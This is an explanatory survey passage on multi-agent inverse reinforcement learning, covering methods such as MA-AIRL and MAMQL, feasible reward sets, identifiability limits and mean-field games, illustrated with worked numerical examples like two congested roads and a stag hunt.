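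Suppose an observer expects A to value Thai food 3 points less than Italian and B to value it 1 point more, and then sees the couple always choose Thai. In Lin and colleagues' model players don't make mistakes, so the two differences must add up to at least zero. If the observer was equally unsure about both partners, the most probable differences are now −2 for A and 2 for B. If the prior variance was three times as large for A, they are −1.5 and 1.5. If the observer had instead expected 3 for A and −1 for B, the most probable differences would stay the same, because they already add up to more than zero.

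Lin and colleagues tested their methods on two small grid games in which two players tried to get home. When the players cooperated in the first game, the error in the inferred rewards was 0.0015, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. The error was 0.061 for a method that treated the other player as part of the environment and 0.104 for an older method that assumed a Nash equilibrium.

These tests favoured the method. The players followed exactly the solution concept it assumed, and their moves always worked as intended, except at two barriers in the second game. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they built in strong prior information, such as the assumption that the rewards depended mostly on reaching home.

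A simulated football game shows how much the prior can matter even when players compete. Lin and colleagues watched two opponents, inferred their rewards, and trained a new player on those rewards. They then had it play 5,000 games against an opponent that knew the true rewards. With the weakest prior, the new player lost 32% of its games and drew the rest. With the strongest prior and the same recorded behaviour, it won 25% and lost 25%. The assumption that made the most difference was that a player's chance of scoring depends only on where that player is standing.

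### Turning a discriminator into a reward

Lin and colleagues' methods require a complete record of what both players would do in every situation, which is practical only in small games. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL for larger games. It learns a reward for each agent from samples of behaviour, and it must be able to run the game but doesn't require a model of how the game works.

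MA-AIRL is based on what Yu and colleagues call a *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. Players take turns choosing their actions again, using the noisy rule to respond to what the others are currently doing. After many rounds, the frequency of each combination of actions settles, and those frequencies are the equilibrium.

This process leads the two friends at the park to the same gate 98% of the time, and they use each gate equally often. A noisy joint planner would produce the same pattern, so giving each agent a separate reward doesn't rule out teamwork in theory. In practice, the policies that MA-AIRL trains are less coordinated, because each agent chooses without seeing the others' current choices.

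During training, each agent has its own policy and its own discriminator. The algorithm runs the current policies in the game and collects samples of what they do. Each discriminator then compares these with the demonstrations and estimates the probability that a given action came from a demonstrator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

Here q is the probability the agent's current policy gives to the action, and f is a function the discriminator learns. The policy then trains on the score log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log q, and the cycle repeats.

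Suppose a demonstrator faces a single choice between left and right and goes left 80% of the time, while the new policy goes left 50% of the time. If the choice is left, an ideal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 that it came from the demonstrator. If the choice is right, the probability is 0.29. The scores are 0.47 for left and −0.92 for right, so the policy learns to go left more often. Once it goes left 80% of the time, the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.5 to either choice, and both scores are zero.

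The function f still contains useful information at that point. It equals log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right. The difference is 1.39, which is how much more left must be worth to an agent with β = 1 for it to go left 80% of the time. MA-GAIL, a related method that imitates agents without recovering their rewards, does not build q into its discriminator. When its training succeeds, the discriminator gives every action a probability of one half, so its output no longer contains information about rewards.

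When choices have consequences later, f also includes what the agent expects to gain afterwards. Yu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is the inferred reward. The second part has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb changes in reward that don't affect behaviour.

### Good imitation with poor rewards

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in simulated games where they knew the true rewards. In one, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark. In another, one agent tried to reach a target while an opponent tried to keep it away. The researchers measured how well the trained agents played and how closely the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones.

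In these experiments, agents played about as well as the demonstrators even when the inferred rewards were only roughly right. In the speaker and listener game, agents trained by MA-GAIL scored −12.81, compared with −12.71 for the demonstrators and −125.8 for agents that moved at random, although the correlation between MA-GAIL's output and the true reward was only 0.61. In the keep-away game, an agent trained by MA-AIRL scored −6.79 against an expert opponent, compared with −6.80 for the original expert. The correlation between that agent's inferred and true rewards was 0.72, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Averaged over both players in that game, the correlation was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

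In the cooperative games, MA-AIRL learned highly correlated rewards for different agents, although the researchers had not specified that the agents were cooperating. Learning separate rewards can therefore reveal that agents share a goal, which is an advantage over learning a joint reward, where this is assumed.

However, MA-AIRL at best recovers the effective reward on which each agent acts, which can differ from the agent's individual reward. Two friends who each had an altruism level of 1 would therefore look just like two people with identical tastes.

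MA-AIRL also assumes that the demonstrators are in the kind of equilibrium it models, and that their rewards allow only one such equilibrium. An observer who assumed a different kind could infer different rewards from the same behaviour. In the park example, two friends who nearly always use the north gate could care only about meeting if they were in a quantal response equilibrium. In MA-AIRL's equilibrium, friends who cared only about meeting would use both gates equally, so the method would have to infer that these two also liked the north gate.

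Learning a full reward function for every agent can also take a lot of data. *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise for large groups and applies it to highway traffic and to aircraft near airports. All the agents have the same reward function, but a hidden variable in it allows for differences in their behaviour. This isn't a joint reward, since two drivers can each want to get home quickly without caring whether the other does.

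### Averaging over the other agents

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the contest between policies and discriminators with a more direct calculation. Their method, MAMQL, trains a *critic* for each agent, which estimates how valuable each of that agent's actions is. The value depends on what the others do, so the critic averages over their actions:

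Q_i(s, a_i) = Σ π(a_others | s) × Q_i(s, a_i, a_others)

The sum averages over everything the other agents might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. The agent's choice then looks like a single-agent problem, and the noisy rule gives the probability of each action. MAMQL can therefore use a single-agent training method to find a critic that fits the demonstrations. Subtracting the discounted value of the next situation from the action's total value gives the reward. If both values are 10 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

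One of the test games, *Gems*, combines private and shared goals. Each agent can collect private gems, or the agents can collect a shared gem together. A good method has to infer how much an agent values each kind of gem, even though the value of going for the shared gem depends on whether the others will help.

Suppose A values a private gem at 1 and the shared gem at 3, and B goes for the shared gem 60% of the time. On average, going for the shared gem is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, which is 0.8 more than a private gem. At β = 1, A goes for the shared gem 69% of the time. But an agent that valued the two gems at 0.4 and 2 would go for it just as often, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 is also 0.8.

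The observer can separate these explanations only if B's behaviour changes, as with the shopkeeper whose rival might open on Sunday. If B went for the shared gem only 20% of the time, the first agent would do so 40% of the time and the second 50%. In a longer game, some of this variation may occur naturally, because B is more likely to help when it is already near the shared gem.

In three simulated settings, Haynam and colleagues found that MAMQL earned higher average reward than earlier multi-agent methods, learned more efficiently from data and recovered the true rewards more accurately. The improvement was often more than two- to fivefold. The demonstrators were simulated too, so the researchers could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. With human demonstrators, researchers can usually check only whether the learned behaviour matches the human behaviour.

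### Changing the partner

Fu and colleagues simplified the problem further. They estimated every player's policy from the demonstrations, then used ordinary IRL to infer one player's reward at a time, holding the other players' policies fixed. This avoids computing an equilibrium, which is difficult in large games. They proved that if the demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium, their behaviour is also at least approximately an equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

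But they also found that rewards learned in this way can produce bad behaviour when the other players change. Suppose both friends always use the north gate. If B's policy is fixed, A's trips could mean that A wants to meet B or that A likes the north gate, and both explanations reproduce A's behaviour perfectly. If B is then replaced by a friend who always uses the south gate, an agent rewarded for meeting the friend goes south and does so, while an agent rewarded for using the north gate waits there alone. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) note more generally, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that one Nash equilibrium can fit many reward structures, some of which would change the nature of the game.

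Fu and colleagues identified some games, including certain auctions, where their method can determine the rewards uniquely. In those games, the inferred rewards carried over to new settings. In other games, pairing a learned agent with new partners is a harder test of its reward than comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations. The onion-sorting robot worked with people from the researchers' laboratory, but they followed a fixed routine, so the robot never had to adapt to a partner who sorted differently.

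## Why joint behaviour alone does not fix individual rewards

Giving someone a new partner can test a reward that has already been inferred, and sometimes it is the only way to find out which reward is right.

Suppose two friends, A and B, each choose whether to spend Tuesday evenings at a climbing wall or at home. Neither knows in advance what the other will do. B goes half the time and A goes 73% of the time. A's *log-odds* of going, the logarithm of the probability of going divided by the probability of staying home, are 1. Under the noisy choice rule with β = 1, going is therefore worth 1 more to A than staying home, averaged over what B might do.

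A may want company, and gain 2 from going if B is there but nothing otherwise. Or A may simply like climbing, and gain 1 whether or not B is there. Both explanations give an average of 1, so an observer could not tell them apart even after a thousand Tuesdays with B.

Now B moves away, and A's new partner, C, goes 90% of the time. If A wants company, the log-odds rise to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and A goes 86% of the time. If A just likes climbing, the log-odds stay at 1. A might gain u from going when the partner is there and v when the partner isn't. From A's choices with B, we know only that 0.5u + 0.5v = 1, which fits infinitely many pairs. If A's log-odds with C are 1.8, then 0.9u + 0.1v = 1.8, and only u = 2 and v = 0 satisfy both equations.

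This would show that A values going together, but not why. The 2 could reflect A's own pleasure in company or A's concern for a friend who would otherwise have nobody to hold the rope. We would need further assumptions about altruism to tell these apart.

### Every reward that fits

An observer can try to describe all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour instead of choosing one. Freihaut and Ramponi define the *feasible reward set* of a Markov game as every combination of individual reward functions under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. This condition compares a player's options only while the others keep to their observed policies, so it does not limit what the player would get if the others did something else.

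Suppose two hunters always hunt a stag together. The table shows an ordinary stag hunt and two other games that, according to Freihaut and Ramponi, fit the same behaviour. Each game is symmetric, so the table shows only one hunter's payoffs.

| What the hunters do | Ordinary stag hunt | Game where the stag is always better | Game where one hunter can safely take a hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 | 2 | 2 |
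| This hunter hunts the stag, the other takes a hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| This hunter takes a hare, the other hunts the stag | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both take hares | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium in all three games, but their other equilibria differ. Both hunters taking hares is also an equilibrium in the ordinary stag hunt, but not in the other two games. When one hunter can safely take a hare, there are equilibria in which exactly one of them does. A hunter who learned that the other was about to take a hare should also take one in the ordinary stag hunt, but go for the stag in the other two games.

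The feasible set even includes games in which the hunters are opponents. Suppose that if one hunter takes a hare while the other hunts the stag, the first loses 1 and the second gains 1, and that all other outcomes are worth 0 to both. Neither hunter would leave the stag, so they would behave as a team would.

Freihaut and Ramponi showed that choosing the wrong reward from the feasible set can lead to large errors. Suppose an observer knows the players' equilibrium exactly, picks any feasible reward that isn't constant, and finds an equilibrium for that reward. For any way of picking, there is a game in which some player following the new equilibrium could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) under the true reward by deviating. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that is about ten times the largest single-step reward. In their game, one choice at the start determines where the players spend the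 rest of the game, so a bad choice lowers their reward at every later step.

Different equilibria of a game can have very different values, so a reward that fits one equilibrium may not fit the others. A single agent doesn't raise this problem, because all of its optimal policies are equally good. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that an observer who knew every equilibrium of the true game could use a much smaller feasible set of rewards. But the observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and even computing one is intractable in general.

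### How quickly an observer can learn the set

In practice, the observer also has to estimate the players' policies from a limited record. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how long that record must be. In its model, two players repeatedly play a game in which each has n actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. They choose their actions with fixed probabilities that form a Nash equilibrium. An estimate of the feasible set is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

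For exact equilibria, no fixed number of observed rounds is enough to determine which rewards are feasible. If a player never takes an action, it can be worse than the actions the player does take, or equally good. But if the player takes it once in 10,000 rounds on average, it must be exactly as good, since a perfect player would never choose a worse one. These two cases lead to very different feasible sets, yet an observer would need about 30,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing the action even once, and more if the action were rarer.

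The problem becomes manageable if every action a player uses has some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough rounds to see all of those actions, plus a number proportional to n/ε². The observer can achieve this rate simply by recording how often each player takes each action and returning every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues proved this by taking any table that fits the true probabilities and adjusting it to fit the observed frequencies. Once the observer has seen all the actions in use, the adjustment is at most a small multiple of the error in the frequencies.

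If the players may fall short of their best response by up to α, rare actions matter less and no minimum probability is needed. But the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to n/(ε²α), so it rises tenfold when α falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This is because the players can still take a bad action about α of the time, and small changes in that frequency greatly change how bad that action could be.

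A longer record locates the boundaries of the feasible set more precisely but doesn't reduce the set to a single game. All three games in the table would remain possible however long the hunters kept hunting stags, as would a game in which every payoff is zero.

### What noise adds

Noisy play excludes the zero payoff and reveals more about the others. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to *entropy regularisation*, which gives each player a small bonus for randomness and leads to a quantal response equilibrium. For a player in state s,

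average reward for a = (1/β) log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × average V(s′)

where V is the value of a state to the player, including the bonus, and the averages run over the partner's actions and the possible next states s′. This follows from rearranging the noisy choice rule. Choosing V amounts to choosing a potential, so one part of the ambiguity is the potential shaping familiar from single agents.

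The other part comes from the average on the left. If two players have ten actions each, each player has 100 rewards in every state, one for each joint action, but the formula gives only ten averages. The climbing example is the smallest case, with two unknown gains and one average.

In simple simulated games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from noisy players were much closer to the true ones and created no new pure equilibria. Their claim that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique holds only when there is enough noise. The two friends at the park, for example, had three equilibria at β = 1. The formula doesn't depend on uniqueness, because it describes each player's response to what the partner actually does. But anyone using the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in a new game could still face several equilibria.

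Inferring rewards from noisy behaviour may also take a lot of data. Freihaut and Ramponi calculated how much is enough if the observer can sample any joint action in any state and each player takes every action with at least some minimum probability. Halving the permitted error multiplies their figure by four, and halving the minimum probability multiplies it by 16. The figure also grows with the number of joint actions, which doubles with each new team member if every member has two actions.

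### Assumptions that remove the average

Some assumptions about the reward make the average less of a problem. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that a player's reward can be identified up to a constant if it is the sum of two parts, one depending on the player's own action and the other on the partner's, and if the observer sees the game under two sufficiently different sets of conditions.

The money-allotting games of Colman and colleagues had this form, since each player's choice added a fixed amount to both players' earnings. But the assumption excludes many shared goals. Suppose A gains 2 if both climbers turn up and nothing otherwise. A sum of separate parts can't produce this reward, because each climber's choice would have to add nothing alone, yet the two would have to add 2 together. The assumption also excludes the friends who want to choose the same gate.

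*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is only one payoff table to find and both players' behaviour gives evidence about it. The paper also assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. If the players have ten actions each, their choices give 9 + 9 = 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights. The paper proves that the weights are unique exactly when the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. Otherwise, many payoff tables remain possible.

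The same counting works for a noisy pair with a joint reward, who also share a single payoff table. In both cases the extra information comes from assuming how the players' interests are related, but an observer of a real team often wants to discover that relationship.

### Which changes are informative

An economist can observe the same player in several situations instead of restricting the reward. Liu and Lin worked out how many situations this takes. They assume that the player chooses noisily in a known way, has a known discount factor and keeps the same payoffs throughout, and that the other players act independently of each other in any given state.

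Two kinds of change are useful, and they reveal different things. A change in how actions affect the state can rule out potential shaping, because the discounted payments that cancelled under the old rules no longer cancel. A change in the other players' policies separates payoffs that had the same average. If payoffs may depend freely on what the others do, the economist needs at least two sets of rules for how the state changes. The economist also needs at least

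(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

different policies by the other players, rounded up, where M is the number of states and B is the number of combinations of actions the others can take. With two states and one partner who has two actions, that is three policies.

Two partners were enough in the climbing example because only the difference between going and staying home mattered. When one evening affects the next, A may also care about something that doesn't depend on A's action that evening, such as whether the partner gets any exercise. This can influence A only by making some states more attractive to reach, so it has no influence if its average over the partner's actions is the same in every state. With two states and two partner actions, such a payoff consists of four numbers. For it to have no influence under a given partner policy, the two states' averages must be equal, which gives one equation.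 Three policies therefore leave only a constant added to all four numbers, which no behaviour can reveal.

The economist needs fewer policies when payoffs are simpler. Suppose five teammates have two actions each and there are at least 32 states. If a member's payoff can depend on every combination of the teammates' actions, the economist needs 33 policies. If each teammate's action only adds to or subtracts from the payoff, seven policies are enough. In that case, one set of rules for the state may also be enough.

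Meeting these counts doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, because the policies may be very similar. Suppose we already know that A's log-odds with B are 1, and the new partner comes 60% of the time instead of 90%. It would take about 560 evenings for the difference between the two predictions to be twice the sampling error. If the new partner came 51% of the time, it would take about 51,000 evenings.

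The problem is worse when a payoff depends on several partners at once. Suppose A gains 1 if two partners both come or both stay away, and loses 1 if only one comes. When each partner comes half the time, A's average gain is zero, and it stays at zero if only one of them starts coming 60% of the time. If both do, it rises to 0.04, whereas the average for a payoff of 1 or −1 that depended on a single partner would rise to 0.2. At 51%, the joint effect falls to 0.0004 and the single-partner effect to 0.02. So when the change in the partners' habits is ten times smaller, measuring the effect of one partner takes about 100 times as much data, and measuring a joint effect of two takes about 10,000 times as much.

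Liu and Lin proved that no amount of variety in how the state changes can overcome this limit. Their proof considers payoffs, like the one for matching partners, that average to zero unless all the partners concerned change their habits together. This is discouraging for research on teams, because when a goal needs everyone present, each member's payoff depends on all the others jointly. However, the limit depends on the partners acting independently, which may not be true of teammates who coordinate.

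Data on American Airlines and Southwest illustrate the difficulty. Liu and Lin looked at 241 routes on which both airlines appeared, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 quarterly records. Even the payoff difference involving Southwest's presence that was easiest to estimate had a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour covered a range of only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much data.

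### When the decision rule is unknown too

All of these results assume that the observer knows how rewards lead to actions. Suppose A likes only climbing but chooses more carefully when expecting company, so that β rises from 1 to 1.8 on evenings with C. A's log-odds would then rise to 1.8 on those evenings, exactly as if A wanted company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

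Some of the other pairs that fit are just as strange. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they actually take, and always takes the most rewarding action. In another, they get −1 for it and always take the least rewarding action. Every plausible explanation also has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse but plans against their own wants, and so acts the same way.

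Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity would often favour such explanations, even though they are contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so their program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone. The strange pairs need only the behaviour program and a few extra lines. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. The opposite explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is almost exactly as simple as the original.

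An assistant that makes no assumption about the planner has no safe way to serve the person. Whatever it does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Watching the person in more situations wouldn't necessarily help, because an unrestricted planner can behave differently in each one.

### A couple's decision rule

For a group, the planner is the rule that turns the members' rewards into their joint behaviour. The couple in the earlier example choose Thai food over Italian 88% of the time, which means log-odds of 2. The table lists some explanations for this rate at β = 1.

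| How the couple decide | A's value for Thai minus Italian | B's value for Thai minus Italian |
|---|---|---|
| They add up their values | 3 | −1 |
| A chooses alone | 2 | Anything |
| They add A's value and subtract B's | 3 | 1 |
| They favour the food with the lower total | −3 | 1 |
| They follow a habit | Anything | Anything |

A group's behaviour is harder to interpret than one person's because an observer can reverse each member's reward separately and still explain the same choices. If A and B are a couple who choose dinners together, the observer can reverse B's tastes and assume that the couple's decision rule gives B's wishes negative weight. Every explanation therefore has four versions for a couple and 1,024 for a group of ten, all nearly as simple as each other. The observer can also swap the partners' tastes along with their roles in the decision, so the dinners don't show which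 of them likes Thai food.

Another problem is that an observer who preferred simple explanations would tend to choose a joint reward, which contains no information about either partner. The shortest sensible explanation of the dinners is that the couple act as one person who values Thai food 2 points more than Italian, because this needs one reward function and no rule for combining two.

Separate records of each partner's meals would help only if the observer assumes that people eating alone usually choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. It defines what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply it.

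### Enough for a given purpose

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that some such assumption is necessary, but the assumption doesn't have to be a complete theory of how people decide. They hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, which would be impossible without some shared assumptions.

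In household economics, for example, Chiappori and Ekeland assumed only that a couple's choices are efficient, however the partners reach them. This assumption rules out couples who give one partner's wishes negative weight. If some goods are used by only one partner and the partners' influence changes, the assumption is enough to infer a good deal about each partner's tastes.

Players who are still learning can supply useful variation without anyone arranging it. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this variation to infer an unknown rule that pays players according to their joint actions, such as a system of congestion tolls. The method guesses a rule and calculates what each player would have earned from every alternative action, given what the others did. It then predicts how the players will adjust and improves the guess to fit their next actions. Different payment rules can lead to the same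 equilibrium, but players often reach it by different routes. An and Du proved that, under a noisy choice rule, observing these adjustments can identify the differences between the payoffs of a player's own actions. In simulations, the method worked with up to about a hundred participants, but it requires a model of how the players learn.

How much an observer needs to know also depends on how the inferred rewards will be used. Liu and Lin note that knowing a player's payoffs up to a constant is enough to predict its best responses to a given change, but not its absolute welfare. For example, an observer might predict exactly when A will go climbing without knowing how well off A is.

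Bergerault and colleagues take this idea further and aim only for a reward that leads to good decisions. In their model, a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds noisily. Suppose B wants A to get some exercise but finds climbing a chore. If A likes climbing for its own sake, B can stay home and A will still go 73% of the time, but if A goes for company, A's attendance will fall to 50%. B only needs to know how A would respond to the policies B might choose, not everything A values, but B can't learn this by always going half the time.

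Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, if the leader sees the follower's responses to only one policy, no method can guarantee with better than even odds that the leader's loss will stay below a certain amount, however much data the leader has. The leader therefore has to try different policies. Their algorithm estimates the follower's reward, chooses the policy whose response should be most informative about what is still uncertain, and repeats. It doesn't try to correct errors that would never change the follower's response, because those errors don't increase the leader's loss.

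If β is known and the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, then after an initial period of exploration, quadrupling the number of observations halves the guaranteed upper bound on the loss. No method can improve on that rate in general. The initial period can be very long if the follower is nearly perfect, because such a follower rarely takes any action but the best.

In a simulation of wildlife protection, rangers chose patrols and a poacher responded. Over 50 runs, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from patrols already at equilibrium. The simulated poacher followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the game had no changing state. Bergerault and colleagues leave open how a leader should experiment when current actions affect later situations, as they do in most teamwork.

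## When a crowd is mistaken for a team

A city's drivers have far too many joint actions for any computer to list. Researchers who model groups of this size often use *mean-field games*, in which each agent responds to the crowd as a whole rather than to particular people in it. For example, a driver deciding whether to take the ring road wants to know how busy it will be.

The model has infinitely many agents, all with the same reward function. At each step an agent is in some state, such as a road, and the *mean field* is the share of the population in each state. An agent's reward and next state depend on its own state, its action and the mean field. No single agent can change the mean field, so an agent who knows how the mean field will develop faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

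Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, distinguish two things that a population's behaviour can represent. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the mean field that results when everyone follows that policy. In a *social optimum*, everyone follows the common policy with the highest average reward, as a team with a joint reward would. We check for an equilibrium by asking whether one agent could gain by switching policy while everyone else keeps theirs, and for a social optimum by asking whether the average would rise if everyone switched.

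### Two roads

Suppose that many drivers travel between two towns every morning, and that two roads connect the towns. The travel time on the first road is c times the share of drivers using it, and on the second it is always 1. Let c = 1. The first road is then faster unless everyone is on it, so selfish drivers all take it and each has a travel time of 1. This is the only equilibrium, because anyone on the second road could save time by switching.

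A planner would do better. If a share x of the drivers take the first road, the average travel time is cx² + (1 − x). With c = 1, this is lowest at x = ½, where half the drivers have a travel time of 0.5, the other half have a travel time of 1, and the average is 0.75.

Suppose an observer sees everyone on the first road, knows that the second costs 1, and believes that a planner assigned the drivers. Moving one driver to the second road would change that driver's cost from c to 1 and reduce the other drivers' total cost by c. The planner would leave everyone on the first road only if 2c were no more than 1. The observer must therefore conclude that c is at most 0.5, which understates congestion by half or more. An observer who assumed selfish drivers would conclude, correctly but less precisely, that c is at most 1.

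The mistake could affect policy. A toll of 0.5 on the first road would make selfish drivers split evenly and would cut the average travel cost from 1 to 0.75. An official who believed that c was at most 0.5 would see no need for a toll.

Chen and colleagues remark that a social optimum is a kind of equilibrium, and that if a game has only one equilibrium, it is also the social optimum. The two-road example contradicts both claims. Average travel time is 1 at the only equilibrium and 0.75 at the optimum. The optimum isn't an equilibrium, because a driver on the second road could save 0.5 by switching. The remark therefore wrongly suggests that an observer inferring preferences can safely treat a crowd as a team whenever the game has a single equilibrium.

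In most mean-field games, the equilibrium differs from what a planner would choose. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, proved for a class of games in continuous time that an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting point only if an agent who changes position leaves the others' total cost unchanged. They note that games seldom have this property. On the two roads, a driver who joins the first road slows everyone already there. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, measure the loss by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost a planner could achieve. For the two roads, that is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33.

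### One decision-maker for a whole population

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) makes inference in large populations manageable by treating the population as one decision-maker, so that an observer can apply ordinary IRL. This decision-maker's state is the whole mean field, its action is a rule for how people in each state move, and its reward is the population's average reward. Yang and colleagues used this method to model how social media users moved between topics, and it predicted the changes much better than the alternatives they tried.

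Earlier researchers believed they had proved that the single decision-maker's best plan was also an equilibrium among individuals. Chen and colleagues showed that it is instead a social optimum, so the method is valid only if the population cooperates fully. The single decision-maker considers how moving people changes the crowd everyone will face next, whereas an individual user takes that crowd as given.

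Good predictions can't show that the population is cooperating. *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (Li, Zhang and Zhao, 2017) proves that in a broad class of games, under mild conditions, the selfish equilibrium is also the optimum of a modified social welfare problem. In the two-road example, selfish drivers with a congestion cost of c split between the roads exactly as a planner would split them if the cost were c/2. Changing the cost of the second road would not reveal which model is right, because both predict the same new split. To tell them apart, the observer would have to time a journey on the first road.

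### Comparing one driver with the crowd

Chen and colleagues' method infers the reward from records of individual agents. It first averages the records to estimate the mean field at each step. It then takes a candidate reward function, holds the estimated mean field fixed, and works backwards from the last step to compute a single agent's best response. If the recorded agents would have earned less than this best response under the candidate reward, the method adjusts the reward to shrink the shortfall, and repeats the calculation. A shortfall of zero means that no agent could have gained by changing its behaviour alone, so the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium under that reward. The older population-level method also aims for a shortfall of zero, but measures it against the best that the whole population could do.

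Suppose c is really 2. Selfish drivers then use the two roads equally, because with half of them on the first road, 2 × ½ = 1 and the roads are equally good for each driver. The table shows how both methods would assess three guesses at c.

| Guess for c | Average cost of the recorded drivers | Lowest cost for a driver who chooses alone | Lowest average cost for a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
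| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The individual-level method gives c = 2, the value at which the recorded drivers do as well as a driver who chooses alone. The population-level method instead gives c = 1, the value at which they do as well as a planner could make them do.

In practice, the reward function is a neural network, and a noisy choice rule with β = 1 replaces the exact best response. The exact best response can jump when the reward changes slightly, which makes it hard to tell which way to adjust the guess at the reward.

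Chen and colleagues proved that with unlimited records, the true reward is among those with an exact shortfall of zero. They call the method a consistent estimator on this basis, but the theorem doesn't rule out other solutions. A reward of zero everywhere also has no shortfall, and neither does any c up to 1 when every driver takes the first road. Chen and colleagues accept that several rewards may fit and settle for one of them, so the problem of feasible reward sets remains.

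### Five models and a battle

The researchers tested both methods on five simulated games with 100 agents and 50 steps. In three games, the recorded agents were in a selfish equilibrium, and in the other two they followed a social optimum. To judge an inferred reward, the researchers computed the social optimum it implied and compared it with the true one. This is a good test for rewards learned from selfish agents because it checks predictions of what would happen if those agents started to cooperate. On the two roads, an observer who had inferred c = 0.5 would wrongly predict that a planner would leave everyone where they were.

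With the original rules, the individual-level method came close to the true optimum in all three selfish games, while the population-level method was further off. Both did well in the two cooperative games. The individual-level method needed fewer runs, because each run produced 100 individual records but only one population record. The researchers then changed how states evolve and recomputed the optima. The table shows how far each method's policy was from the true one, where 0 is a perfect match.

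| Game | What each agent decides | Recorded behaviour | Individual-level error | Population-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Whether to improve its product | Equilibrium | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware | Whether to pay for a repair | Equilibrium | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Which of the three to play | Equilibrium | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus | Whether to go out or keep away from others | Social optimum | 1.54 | 1.89 |
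| Left-right | Which side to move to, to avoid crowding | Social optimum | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method was clearly better in the investment and malware games. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

The cooperative games are a weaker test of the claim that the method works whether or not agents cooperate. If a planner splits drivers evenly when c = 1, an observer who assumes an equilibrium will infer c = 2, which is the earlier mistake in reverse. The left-right game can't reveal this problem, because an even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. The virus game might, because selfish agents ignore the people they could infect. Under the virus game's new rules, policies derived from the inferred rewards lost 38% more than the true optimum with the individual-level method and 33% more with the population-level method.

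In the battle game, two groups of 64 agents fought on a grid. An agent gained 0.2 for attacking an opponent and 5 for destroying one, and lost 1 if an opponent attacked or destroyed it. Attacking earned less when the agent's own side was far away, so the reward depended on the mean field. In the mixed version, each agent received its own reward, while in the cooperative version, each received only its group's average. The individual-level method was more accurate in the mixed version and needed less data in both. But agents in the cooperative version had no separate individual rewards to recover.

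### Swarms

An earlier method used the assumption of identical agents to simplify inference. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, modelled a swarm as a finite number of agents that see only their neighbours. All of them follow the same policy and have the same reward function, which depends on what the agent observes. They proved that if the starting conditions don't favour any agent, two agents who observe the same thing can expect the same future reward. An observer can therefore use single-agent IRL and pool the records of the whole swarm.

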